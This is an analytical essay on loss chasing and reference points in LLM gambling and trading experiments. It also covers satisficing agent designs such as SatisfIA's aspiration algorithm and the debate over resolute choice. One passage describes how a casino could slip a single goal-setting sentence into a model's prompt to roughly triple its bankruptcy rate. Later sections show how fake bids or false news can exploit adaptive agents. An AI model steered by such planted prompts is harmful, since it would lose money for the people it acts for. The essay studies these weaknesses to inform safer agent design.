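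With every bet fixed at $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5% for Gemma to 72% for LLaMA, which lost an average of $60 per game. Larger bets could explain the increase, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three models, setting the fixed bet equal to the maximum allowed when models chose their own bets. Models still went bankrupt more often when they chose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum, although they bet less on average.

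The researchers added between zero and five sentences to the prompt. These asked the model to set a target or maximise its reward, hinted at hidden patterns, or stated the payout or the chance of winning. In the four models they analysed for this, the bankruptcy rate under free betting rose from 11.5% with no added sentences to 59% with all five.

### Setting a target and then raising it

A second task tested the effect of a target more directly. In each round, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the gambles returned 1.8 times the stake with a 50% chance, 3.6 times with a 25% chance, or 9 times with a 10% chance, so they all lost 10% of the stake on average and differed only in risk.

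Asking the models to set their own goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while asking them to maximise their reward made no difference. With a goal, they also chose the riskiest gamble more often. Lee and colleagues found that models raised their target during play in 48–50% of games with the goal prompt, compared with 11–17% without it.

| Model | Bankrupt, no goal | Bankrupt, own goal | Raised target, no goal | Raised target, own goal |
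|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 33% | 2% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 68% | 16% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 42% | 31% | 67% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7% | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 11% | 0% | 35% |

For the first four models, the researchers' software searched the replies for amounts and treated phrases such as "reach $150" as targets, so a model could be recorded as raising its target even if nobody had asked it to set one. A stricter count included an amount only if the model called it a goal or target, or wrote that it was aiming for that amount. Under this count, the share of games with a raised target fell to about zero without the goal prompt and to 25–37% with it. The stricter count is the better measure, and it still shows that models often abandoned targets they had set for themselves.

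Some of the targets were well above past results. GPT-4o-mini, with a balance of $200, wrote that it would aim for at least $500. An aspiration level that averages past results would not rise so far above them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, down to $66, still had the goal of getting back to $100. These are single examples, but they suggest a target that rises after wins and doesn't fall after losses.

A target can raise the risk of bankruptcy even if it never changes. A model that starts with $100 can stop immediately if that is its target, but it has to gamble if its target is $200. If it plays until it either reaches $200 or runs out of money, it must go bankrupt more than half the time, because reaching $200 half the time would mean breaking even on average, and the game loses money on average. The experiment compares having a goal with having none, so it can't show how many of the extra bankruptcies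 came from raising the goal. Gemma raised its target in 35% of games and went bankrupt about as often as before.

The goal prompt could be used for exploitation because it is a single, harmless-looking instruction. If the result carried over, a casino that could get it into GPT-4o-mini's prompt would roughly triple that model's bankruptcy rate. This would be closer to the behaviour of Ebert and Strack's gambler, who never stops gambling, than to a cycle of swaps.

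### Choosing the stake again after a loss

To find out which part of free betting caused the harm, Lee and colleagues also had LLaMA-3.1-8B play the slot machine under four betting rules, each allowing a little more freedom than the last.

| Betting rule | Games with any bet | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 61% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 | 2% |
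| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 87% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 | 5% |
| Model picks a stake every round, up to $70 | 97% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 | 85% |
| Model picks a stake every round, up to $100 | 96% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 | 80% |

Almost all of the increase came from letting the model revise its stake. In a separate comparison of fixed and revisable stakes, bankruptcy rose from 6% to 82% for LLaMA and from 1% to 15% for Gemma. The researchers warn that in this comparison LLaMA bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-stake games, and Gemma in only 21, so part of the gap reflects how often the models bet at all. This affects the rise from 5% to 85% much less, because the model bet in nearly all of those games under both rules.

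The researchers attribute the bankruptcies to loss chasing, but the table shows that the model lost its money by playing on with smaller bets than before. It may have kept playing because being able to change its bet made continuing look safer. After losing a fixed $70 bet, the model has $30 left and must bet all of it or stop. If it can choose a new amount, it can bet $5 and decide again in the next round.

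Some evidence suggests that stakes rise too. Across the six models, bets rose by 58% as a share of the balance after a single loss when the models could choose how much to bet. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10%, only because $10 is a larger part of $90 than of $100. But the measure counts every decrease as zero, so it overstates the average change.

### A share worth exactly 14

Researchers couldn't clearly separate bad forecasts from an attachment to the purchase price in records of human investors. Ouyang and Sui (2026) removed much of this uncertainty in *Dissecting AI Trading*. The share in their experiment paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 after 20 periods. Since 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, the share was worth 14 throughout, and they stated this in the prompt. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and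 4 shares, and kept notes that it could read in the next round. They used fourteen models, mostly in markets where all 20 agents ran on the same model.

Average prices nevertheless rose above 14 and then fell back. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and many wrote about buying overpriced shares to resell them. Pricing accuracy varied widely between models. Prices in the DeepSeek V3 market stayed almost exactly at 14, while those in the Llama 3.1 70B market were typically off by about 11. The newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost perfectly, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

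Ouyang and Sui tested for the disposition effect by comparing agents whose shares were worth more than they had paid with agents whose shares were not. Agents with a paper gain were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers, or 3.3 points after controlling for each agent's price forecasts. In a simpler comparison that did not adjust for differences between rounds and between markets, controlling for forecasts cut the difference from 5.0 to 1.6 points.

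The effect remains after the control, but it is small, and some of it may reflect sensible selling. The researchers treated the shares that agents received at the start as if the agents had bought them for 14. For an agent that had bought no other shares, a paper gain therefore meant that the price was above the share's true value, which is a good reason to sell.

They then wrote prompts that encouraged or discouraged particular tendencies in every agent. The results appear to be average market prices, although the text discusses them as scores for the tendencies.

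| Tendency | Encouraged | No special prompt | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition effect | 15.2 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| Following price trends | 22.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Believing that "this time is different" | 22.5 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Loss aversion | 14.1 | 17.0 | 16.8 |

Neither prompt about the disposition effect made a statistically significant difference, and the prices don't show whether agents sold more or fewer of their winners. Encouraging agents to follow trends or believe in a new era inflated the bubble, and discouraging either one shrank it. The prompt that encouraged loss aversion brought the price almost to 14, so more fear of losses improved pricing in this market.

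### Purchase prices and past peaks

An agent can have more than one reference point. A share bought at $300 that rose to $450 and then fell to $370 is a gain of $70 from the purchase price or a loss of $80 from the peak. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, used such cases to test three models from 2024. Each model owned 10 shares bought at $300 and had to decide whether to buy or sell. The researchers ran each situation 100 times.

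GPT-4o sold 97 times when the share had gained value and was at its highest price ever, but 85 times when the share had the same overall gain but had fallen from a higher peak. When the share had lost value, the model bought more 90 times at the lowest price ever and 87 times after a partial recovery. Llama 3.1 8B also became more willing to buy after a fall from a peak, whereas Qwen2.5 7B sold about equally often with or without the earlier peak.

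The peak is the most interesting part of this experiment because the purchase price and the range of current prices stayed the same. Hashimoto and colleagues see the change as a sign that the peak acts as a second reference point. But a peak also gives information about future prices, and they didn't ask the models for forecasts. A model that expects prices to return to earlier levels would sell after a rise and buy after a fall even without loss aversion.

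If the peak does act as a reference point, an exploiter can move it without trading, just by mentioning a different past price. A change from 97 sales to 85 would give him a small advantage, and he would still have to find a pair of trades that turned it into a profit.

### Models that play a part

In some studies, the prompt tells the model what kind of gambler or investor to be. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, told GPT-4.1 that it was rich, middle-income or poor and let it play slot machines for up to 50 rounds. On average, the rich character played 1.1 rounds, starting with $10,000, the middle-income one played 7.8, starting with $500, and the poor one played 37.4, starting with $50.

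Dubedy compares this with the risk-taking that prospect theory predicts after losses. But the poor character had lost nothing when the game began, so the theory explains the result only if the character's reference point was above $50. A simpler explanation is that the prompts told the poor character to take calculated risks to improve its situation and the rich one to avoid unnecessary risk. Dubedy accepts that the model may have been completing a stereotype and that the data can't easily separate the two accounts. The poor character's rating of the risk also hardly changed over the 50 rounds, which suggests that the opening description mattered more than the results.

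In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents trade five American stocks at their actual 2024 prices. The agents ran on four models from 2024 and 2025. Every ten trading days, each agent chose whether to trade on price trends or on company accounts for the next period. The prompt described half of the 32 agents as loss-averse.

Those agents were more likely to stay with their style when returns got worse. When Li and colleagues paired each loss-averse agent with each of the others, the loss-averse one scored higher on this measure in 76–84% of pairs, depending on the model. The measure is loose, because a return can be worse than the previous one and still be a gain. When they removed the personality descriptions and divided GPT-4o-mini agents into two random groups, the figure was 52%, close to chance. The experiment therefore shows that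 models can act loss-averse when prompted to, but gives no evidence that they are loss-averse otherwise.

Other agents were told to care about how much better they would have done with the other style, which resembles having a threshold set by rivals' results. Even with this instruction, only GPT-4o-mini agents showed a statistically significant tendency to switch when the other style was ahead.

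### Arithmetic, imitation or a reference point

Poor arithmetic explains part of the gambling. Lee and colleagues found that stating both the payout and the chance of winning lowered the bankruptcy rate by 5 to 8 percentage points when they compared prompts with the same number of added sentences. Telling the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best helped much more. Under free betting with a $70 maximum, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. Gemini and Gemma apparently could use the conclusion but had not drawn it themselves.

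Poor arithmetic can't explain the effect of the goal prompt so easily. In the investment task, the menu listed the gambles' chances and payouts whether or not the model had a goal, yet bankruptcy nearly doubled when it had one. A model that could not work out the average loss should have done badly in both cases.

Imitation is harder to rule out, because language models learn from text that includes gamblers' stories, finance textbooks and descriptions of the biases that researchers test for. Ouyang and Sui argue that their results go beyond superficial mimicry, partly because prompts changed the agents' behaviour in the expected direction. This is weak evidence, since a model that imitates traders would also respond to a prompt that describes a different kind of trader. The wide differences they observed between models are more persuasive, though the models also learned from different text.

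Lee and colleagues tested a narrower kind of imitation by putting a sample game into the prompt. In six comparisons, a sample in which the player raised the stakes led to clearly more bankruptcies than a cautious sample only once, when Gemini's bankruptcy rate was 52% instead of 21%. A bookkeeping error in the samples may have contributed. The test covers only copying from the prompt, so we can't infer from it what the models had picked up in training.

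The researchers also compared the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma in rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones, allowing for the balance and the round number. Adding this difference to the activity made the models bet more, and removing it lowered the average bet by about 4% of the balance for Gemma and 5% for LLaMA. Bold betting therefore has an internal cause that researchers can manipulate. But they derived the difference from the size of the bets, so it could drive bold betting whatever the reason for it, including a wish to win back losses.

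A model that imitates human text may also have a reference point, because it may have learned from that text to treat losses differently from gains. A more useful test would check whether past wins or losses change a model's bets when everything else is the same. One could give a model $60 and the same slot machine twice, telling it once that it had started with $100 and once that it had started with $20. In the experiments so far, a model that has lost also has less money, which can change its bets even if it has no reference point.

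### Newer models at the poker table

Newer models seem to gamble less desperately when they are short of money. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models from 2026 play six-player poker. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious model, entered about 18%.

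The researchers then gave one player 500 or 100 chips while the others kept 1,000. If having fewer chips made the models gamble to catch up, they should have entered more hands or raised more often. Most did the opposite. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered clearly fewer hands, and Qwen3.6-Plus slightly fewer. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, while Gemini's play hardly changed.

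This result is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test loss chasing. The prompt showed only the current state of the game, so a model with 100 chips had no record that it once had 1,000. The prompt did show that its rivals had more, so the result is some evidence that the models don't try to catch up with rivals. Rong and colleagues also didn't ask the models to set a goal, the instruction that nearly doubled bankruptcies among the older models.

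## Agent designs and proofs: fixing the threshold in advance

Freezing a reference point or threshold stops an exploiter from moving it back and forth and charging for each swap. Freezing the reference point removed the cycle in Munro and Sugden's three-bundle example, and LLaMA-3.1-8B rarely went bankrupt at the slot machine when it could pick its stake only once. But an agent that freezes its threshold has to choose the level before it knows everything about its options, and may choose badly.

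### The price of never revising

Suppose a woman wants to sell her bicycle. Each advertisement costs $2 and brings one offer, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. She can't go back to an offer she has refused. If she accepts only offers of t dollars or more, she needs 100/(100 − t) advertisements on average and sells for (100 + t)/2 on average, so she keeps:

(100 + t)/2 − 200/(100 − t)

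This is highest at t = 80, where she places five advertisements, sells for $90 and keeps $80. A threshold of $70 would leave her with about $78, and a threshold of $90 with about $75.

Suppose she is wrong about the range of offers. If they stop at $50, she refuses every one and keeps paying $2 per offer until she runs out of money. If they reach $200, she sells too soon and nets about $137 on average, whereas a threshold of $172 would have netted her about $172.

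The first mistake can lead to unlimited losses, though it is not a money pump because she never trades in a circle. Her threshold never moves, and the newspaper that prints her advertisements makes a steady profit from her.

### Planned and drifting thresholds

An adaptive threshold can avoid this, depending on how it adapts. The seller could decide in advance how to respond to any information she might get. For example, she could start at $80 and raise her threshold to $172 if an offer above $100 arrives. If the first ten offers are all below $50, she could lower it to $36 for later offers, which is about the best threshold if offers stop at $50. If offers actually go up to $100, the first ten will all be below $50 in only about one search in a thousand, so she will seldom lower her threshold by mistake.

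| Offers run from $0 to | Best threshold if she knew the range | Frozen at $80 | Simple plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | keeps $36 | pays for ever | keeps $16 |
| $100 | keeps $80 | keeps $80 | keeps $80 |
| $200 | keeps $172 | keeps $137 | keeps $158 |

A more sophisticated plan would do better, but this one avoids the disaster in the first row and recovers more than half of the shortfall in the last. Planning ahead also doesn't expose her to the usual pumps. If she judges every plan by the money she expects to keep, she pays for a change only when truthful information makes it worth more than the fee. She may sometimes pay to switch and later pay to switch back, but she doesn't lose money on average by doing so.

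A drifting threshold moves with results even when they carry no information. Suppose the seller knows that offers run from $0 to $100, but her threshold still moves a fifth of the way towards each offer she refuses. After offers of $40 and $30, it has fallen from $80 to $63.60, so she accepts $65. If she had kept to $80, she would have made $80 on average instead of $65, because two low offers don't change the odds of the next one.

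### Fake bids and false news

A dealer who wants to buy the bicycle cheaply can exploit the drifting threshold without lying about the market. He gets three friends to answer her advertisements with offers of $30. She refuses them all, but her threshold falls to $70, $62 and then $55.60, and he buys the bicycle for $56.

The planned threshold is harder to exploit, but the dealer can still do it. With ten friends, he can make it look as if offers stop at $50, and then he gets the bicycle for $36. She could protect herself by waiting for twenty low offers instead of ten. But if the range really does stop at $50, she will have spent $40 by then and will lose about $4 on the whole sale. The more evidence she demands before she lowers her threshold, the more it costs her when offers really are low.

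False news can even produce a cycle. Suppose she has a contract to sell to the dealer for $90. He tells her that bicycles like hers fetch up to $200. Searching now seems to be worth $172, so she pays him $10 to cancel the contract. He then tells her that no one will offer more than $50, and she pays another $10 to restore it. She has the same contract as before but $20 less.

A seller whose threshold was frozen at $80 would have kept the contract, since $90 is good enough. A seller with a planned threshold loses the $20 only if her plan treats the dealer's word as fact. A better plan would also include a rule for how far to trust him, so that she would ignore his third report after the first two contradicted each other. Since the dealer knows more than she does, this loss doesn't show a flaw in her preferences.

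Freezing her threshold protects the seller from the dealer's news, but someone who controls the offers she receives can still exploit her. If the dealer owned the newspaper, he could hold back every offer above $80 and collect $2 per advertisement.

### An agent with a target that moves by rule

SatisfIA, a research project the mathematician Jobst Heitzig helped to start, designs AI agents around this kind of planned revision. Its members worry that an agent told to maximise a quantity will take extreme actions, especially if the quantity only roughly represents what people want, so their agents aim for a stated result instead. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents the general algorithm, which covers several criteria at once. The single-criterion version is easier to follow.

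The agent gets a target for some total, such as the number of apples it brings home, and must hit it on average. This differs from an ordinary aspiration level because exceeding the target is no better than falling short. The agent also has a model of its surroundings that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result.

Before acting, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find a feasibility interval for each situation and each action. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest average total the agent could still get. In SatisfIA's example, the agent starts at home. It can stay there, walk to the market, or take a bus that gets to the market in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings the agent home with nothing. At the market, it can buy three apples or six.

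| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The agent then repeats these steps until the task ends:

1. It gives each action a target of its own. This is the current target if it lies in the action's interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval.
2. It picks one action with a target at or below the current one, and another with a target at or above it.
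3. It chooses between them at random, with the odds set so that their targets average out to the current one.
4. It acts and sees where it ends up.
5. It sets a new target at the same relative position in the new situation's interval as the action's target had in the action's interval.

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples and the agent is choosing between staying at home and taking the bus. Taking the bus can yield anywhere from 2 to 4 apples on average, a range that includes the target, so the agent takes it with certainty. The target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new target is a quarter of the way along that range, at 3.75. It then buys 3 apples with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4. If the bus is late, the new target is 0.

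The target has moved from 2.5 to either 3.75 or 0, depending on luck. The agent hasn't changed its mind, because it could have written down the whole plan before leaving home. The average target is still 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5. Keeping the target at 2.5 would have broken the plan, because the agent would then buy three apples at the market, the closest amount on sale, and average only 2 over many trips.

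### Why the average stays on target

The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where nothing remains to collect and the target is 0. It then shows that, in every earlier situation, neither the choice of action nor the random outcome that follows can change the average.

The choice of action can't shift it, because the agent sets the odds in step 3 to prevent this. To show that luck can't shift it either, write low and high for the ends of an interval, and k for the relative position that the agent carries over in step 5. The new target is low + k × (high − low) for the situation the agent reaches. Each end of the action's interval is the average, over all the situations the action may lead to, of what the agent gains on the way plus the corresponding end of that situation's interval. Since k is the same for all these situations, what the agent gains on the way plus its new target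 averages out to low + k × (high − low) for the action, which is the action's target.

The expected total therefore equals the original target whenever that target lies in the starting interval. No agent could achieve a target outside that interval.

An agent could also meet this standard crudely, by tossing a weighted coin once and then either buying as many apples as possible or staying at home. With a target of 2.5, it would try to buy six apples with probability 5/12. The project's members reject this method because of what it would do when the stakes are higher. An agent asked to restore the average global temperature of pre-industrial times might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm avoids most such extremes but leaves the choice of actions in step 2 open. The agent in the example could have walked to the market with probability 5/6 and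 bought three apples, and otherwise stayed at home with none.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the agent's model is correct. If the bus in fact reaches the market only a third of the time, the agent still aims for 3.75 apples when it arrives, so it averages 1.25 instead of 2.5.

It also assumes that nobody outside the model changes what is feasible. A merchant who waits for the agent to arrive and then sells only packs of six would raise the average to 4. In the project's example, the household sets each week's target at 26 apples minus its current stock. A merchant who steals five apples on Monday can therefore sell the household five more on Tuesday, even though the rule is fixed in advance and the household follows it perfectly.

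Prices are a bigger gap, because an agent with a target only for apples has no reason to refuse any price. A merchant could take all the agent's money while the agent kept its average at 2.5. The agent could also pay a dollar each time to swap one apple for another, like the satisficer that doesn't mind paying.

Dima and colleagues' version for several criteria can close much of this gap. In one of their examples, an agent has to buy ten apples or oranges in all, for no more than €1 each. If the model includes every offer a trader might make, the agent can't pay more than €10 on average, however many swaps the trader proposes. But a merchant who knows the limit can still charge the full €10 for fruit worth €5, and do it again with the next task. And since the limit applies only to the average, a one-in-ten chance of a €100 bill would also satisfy it.

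### Several goals at once

With more than one criterion, the target becomes a set of acceptable combinations. Dima and colleagues require this set to be convex, meaning that a mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The feasible averages now form a region with many corners instead of an interval, and computing that region would take too long. The algorithm therefore uses a simpler shape inside it. For two criteria, this shape is a triangle, and each corner is the result of following one fixed policy to the end.

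The agent then passes on its position in the triangle, just as the apple buyer passes on its position in the interval. If the target is a whole set, the agent moves a copy of the set into the next triangle and shrinks it until it fits. Dima and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected totals acceptable if the first triangle overlaps the target set. They also prove that a suitable triangle exists whenever the goal is feasible. They don't prove how long it takes to find one, but in randomly generated test problems the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of criteria.

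The method also gives an ordinary satisficer an upper limit. If an agent is first told to get at least a certain amount, its target range may shrink until it ends below the highest amount still possible. The agent then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

Dima and colleagues suggest using an agent's freedom to choose among actions to make it safer, for instance by having it prefer actions with predictable results or pick at random among adequate ones. A designer could also use this freedom to make the agent keep what it has when a swap would bring no benefit.

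### Learning what is feasible

SatisfIA's first agents learned by trial and error, without a model of their environment, and had mixed results. They used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total it will collect after each possible action and corrects the estimates as it goes.

The simplest design aimed, at every step, for a fixed fraction of the way from the worst action to the best. Its estimates converged, but the fraction predicted the final result poorly. In one small example, the best policy collects 20, but aiming halfway at each step collects an average of 5 instead of 10.

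A second design, which rescaled its target after each step much as the apple buyer does, was unstable. Early in training its estimates were too low, so it chose the most rewarding actions and overshot. Later it brought its average back down by avoiding rewards towards the end of each run. Subtracting what the agent had already received from its target worked better in these tests, although that method is not guaranteed to work. An agent with a target of 10 that receives 15 at the first step then has a target of −5, and it may have no way of losing 5.

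A third design learned the upper and lower limits separately. In a boat-racing game and a repeated choice between slot machines, it caught up with the subtraction method after a million training steps, but it did badly in an empty room where it had to reach the exit. These agents need accurate estimates of how good each action is, which take longer to learn than simply which action is best, as a maximising agent does. Dima and colleagues are more hopeful, and report that preliminary experiments with a single criterion suggest learning can work.

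Nobody in these tests tried to mislead the agents. Someone who could distort an agent's experience while it learned its limits would have much the same power over it as the dealer with his ten friends.

### McClennen's case for keeping to the plan

A planned threshold protects an agent only if the agent follows the plan. After a few low offers, the bicycle seller may want to accept $60, although she has learned nothing new. A sophisticated seller foresees this and pays someone $5 to turn down offers below $80 for her, which leaves her with $75 on average. A resolute seller turns them down herself and averages $80.

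McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, bases his case for resolute choice on losses like that $5 fee. Neither the seller who makes the plan nor the later self who must carry it out gains from the fee. Binding oneself also reduces freedom and flexibility. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, but he will be helpless if the crew mutinies. A sophisticated agent accepts these losses only because it expects to reconsider at every step, so McClennen concludes that it has a reason to stop reconsidering. Decision theorists already tell agents to look ahead because those that do so lose less, and he thinks the same argument supports going further, to resolute choice.

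McClennen's resolute agent keeps to a plan only as long as events unfold as it expected, and it may revise the plan when it learns something new about the outcomes. It is much closer to the seller with a planned threshold than to the one who pays for ever. McClennen also accepts that the case weakens if an agent doubts its own ability to choose rationally.

The most direct reply is that resolute choice is impossible. McClennen (1990), in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, describes the objection that people can make resolutions but not carry them out, because at each point they choose as if facing the decision for the first time. If so, the seller who counts on her resolve will sell for $60, and paying the $5 was sensible. Heimer and colleagues' coin tossers give this some support, since most of those with a non-binding limit kept betting when they reached it, and some people seemed to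 want a binding one.

In *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, another chapter of the same book, McClennen argues that agents with unorthodox preferences need not suffer sure losses, and that the danger is mainly to agents that don't look ahead. The later money pump in which an agent pays a dollar to keep A weakens this defence, because it works against agents that do look ahead, though not against resolute ones.

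### Gustafsson's case against

Gustafsson asks what a resolute agent does when its plan conflicts with its preference. He finds six answers in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its present preference | The reason for making the plan has lost its force by then |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | This concedes that the old preferences were at fault |
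| It makes itself unable to deviate | People can still break their plans, and a way to prevent this would be an extra option, which could have a price |
| It has a higher-order preference for keeping to plans | Such a preference already belongs among its overall preferences |
| It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it |
| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This doesn't stop it from paying to keep A, and deviating would be just as rational |

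The first objection is the central one. Holding out for $80 served the seller's aims when she made her plan, but it no longer does if she now prefers $60 today, all things considered. McClennen would answer that she can see, both now and later, that people who reason like this end up paying the $5. That is an argument for being a resolute person, but Gustafsson's argument is about which preferences are rational, and resolute choice could be a good policy even for an agent whose preferences are irrational.

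For anyone designing an agent, which kind of agent does best matters more. A SatisfIA agent also avoids most of the dispute. Its choice at the market depends on how it got there. With an original target of 2.5, it buys exactly three apples if it walked but may buy six if it came by bus, although the packs on sale are the same. This breaks the principle that only what lies ahead should matter, unless we count the agent's current target as part of what it wants. But the agent doesn't prefer more apples to fewer, so it has no reason to deviate from its plan. It fits the last row of the table, where Gustafsson objects to making adherence to the plan a requirement of rationality but doesn't claim that keeping to the plan would be a mistake.

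The dispute matters more for agents that do feel temptation, and two well-known puzzles support opposite conclusions about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes both. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would receive the money before you had to drink, and you could keep it even if you didn't. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier think that a rational agent would form the intention, collect the money and then drink. Many people find this absurd, because by then the agent gains nothing by drinking.

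In Warren Quinn's puzzle, a man wears a device with 1,001 settings of electric current. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so one more step always looks worthwhile, but if he takes them all he ends up in agony. Nearly everyone agrees that he should stop somewhere. Michael Bratman argues that he should choose a setting in advance and keep to it, because he would regret repeatedly revising his plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he doesn't need a plan. He only has to stop while the pain is still acceptable, and he may stop at setting 14 without having chosen it beforehand.
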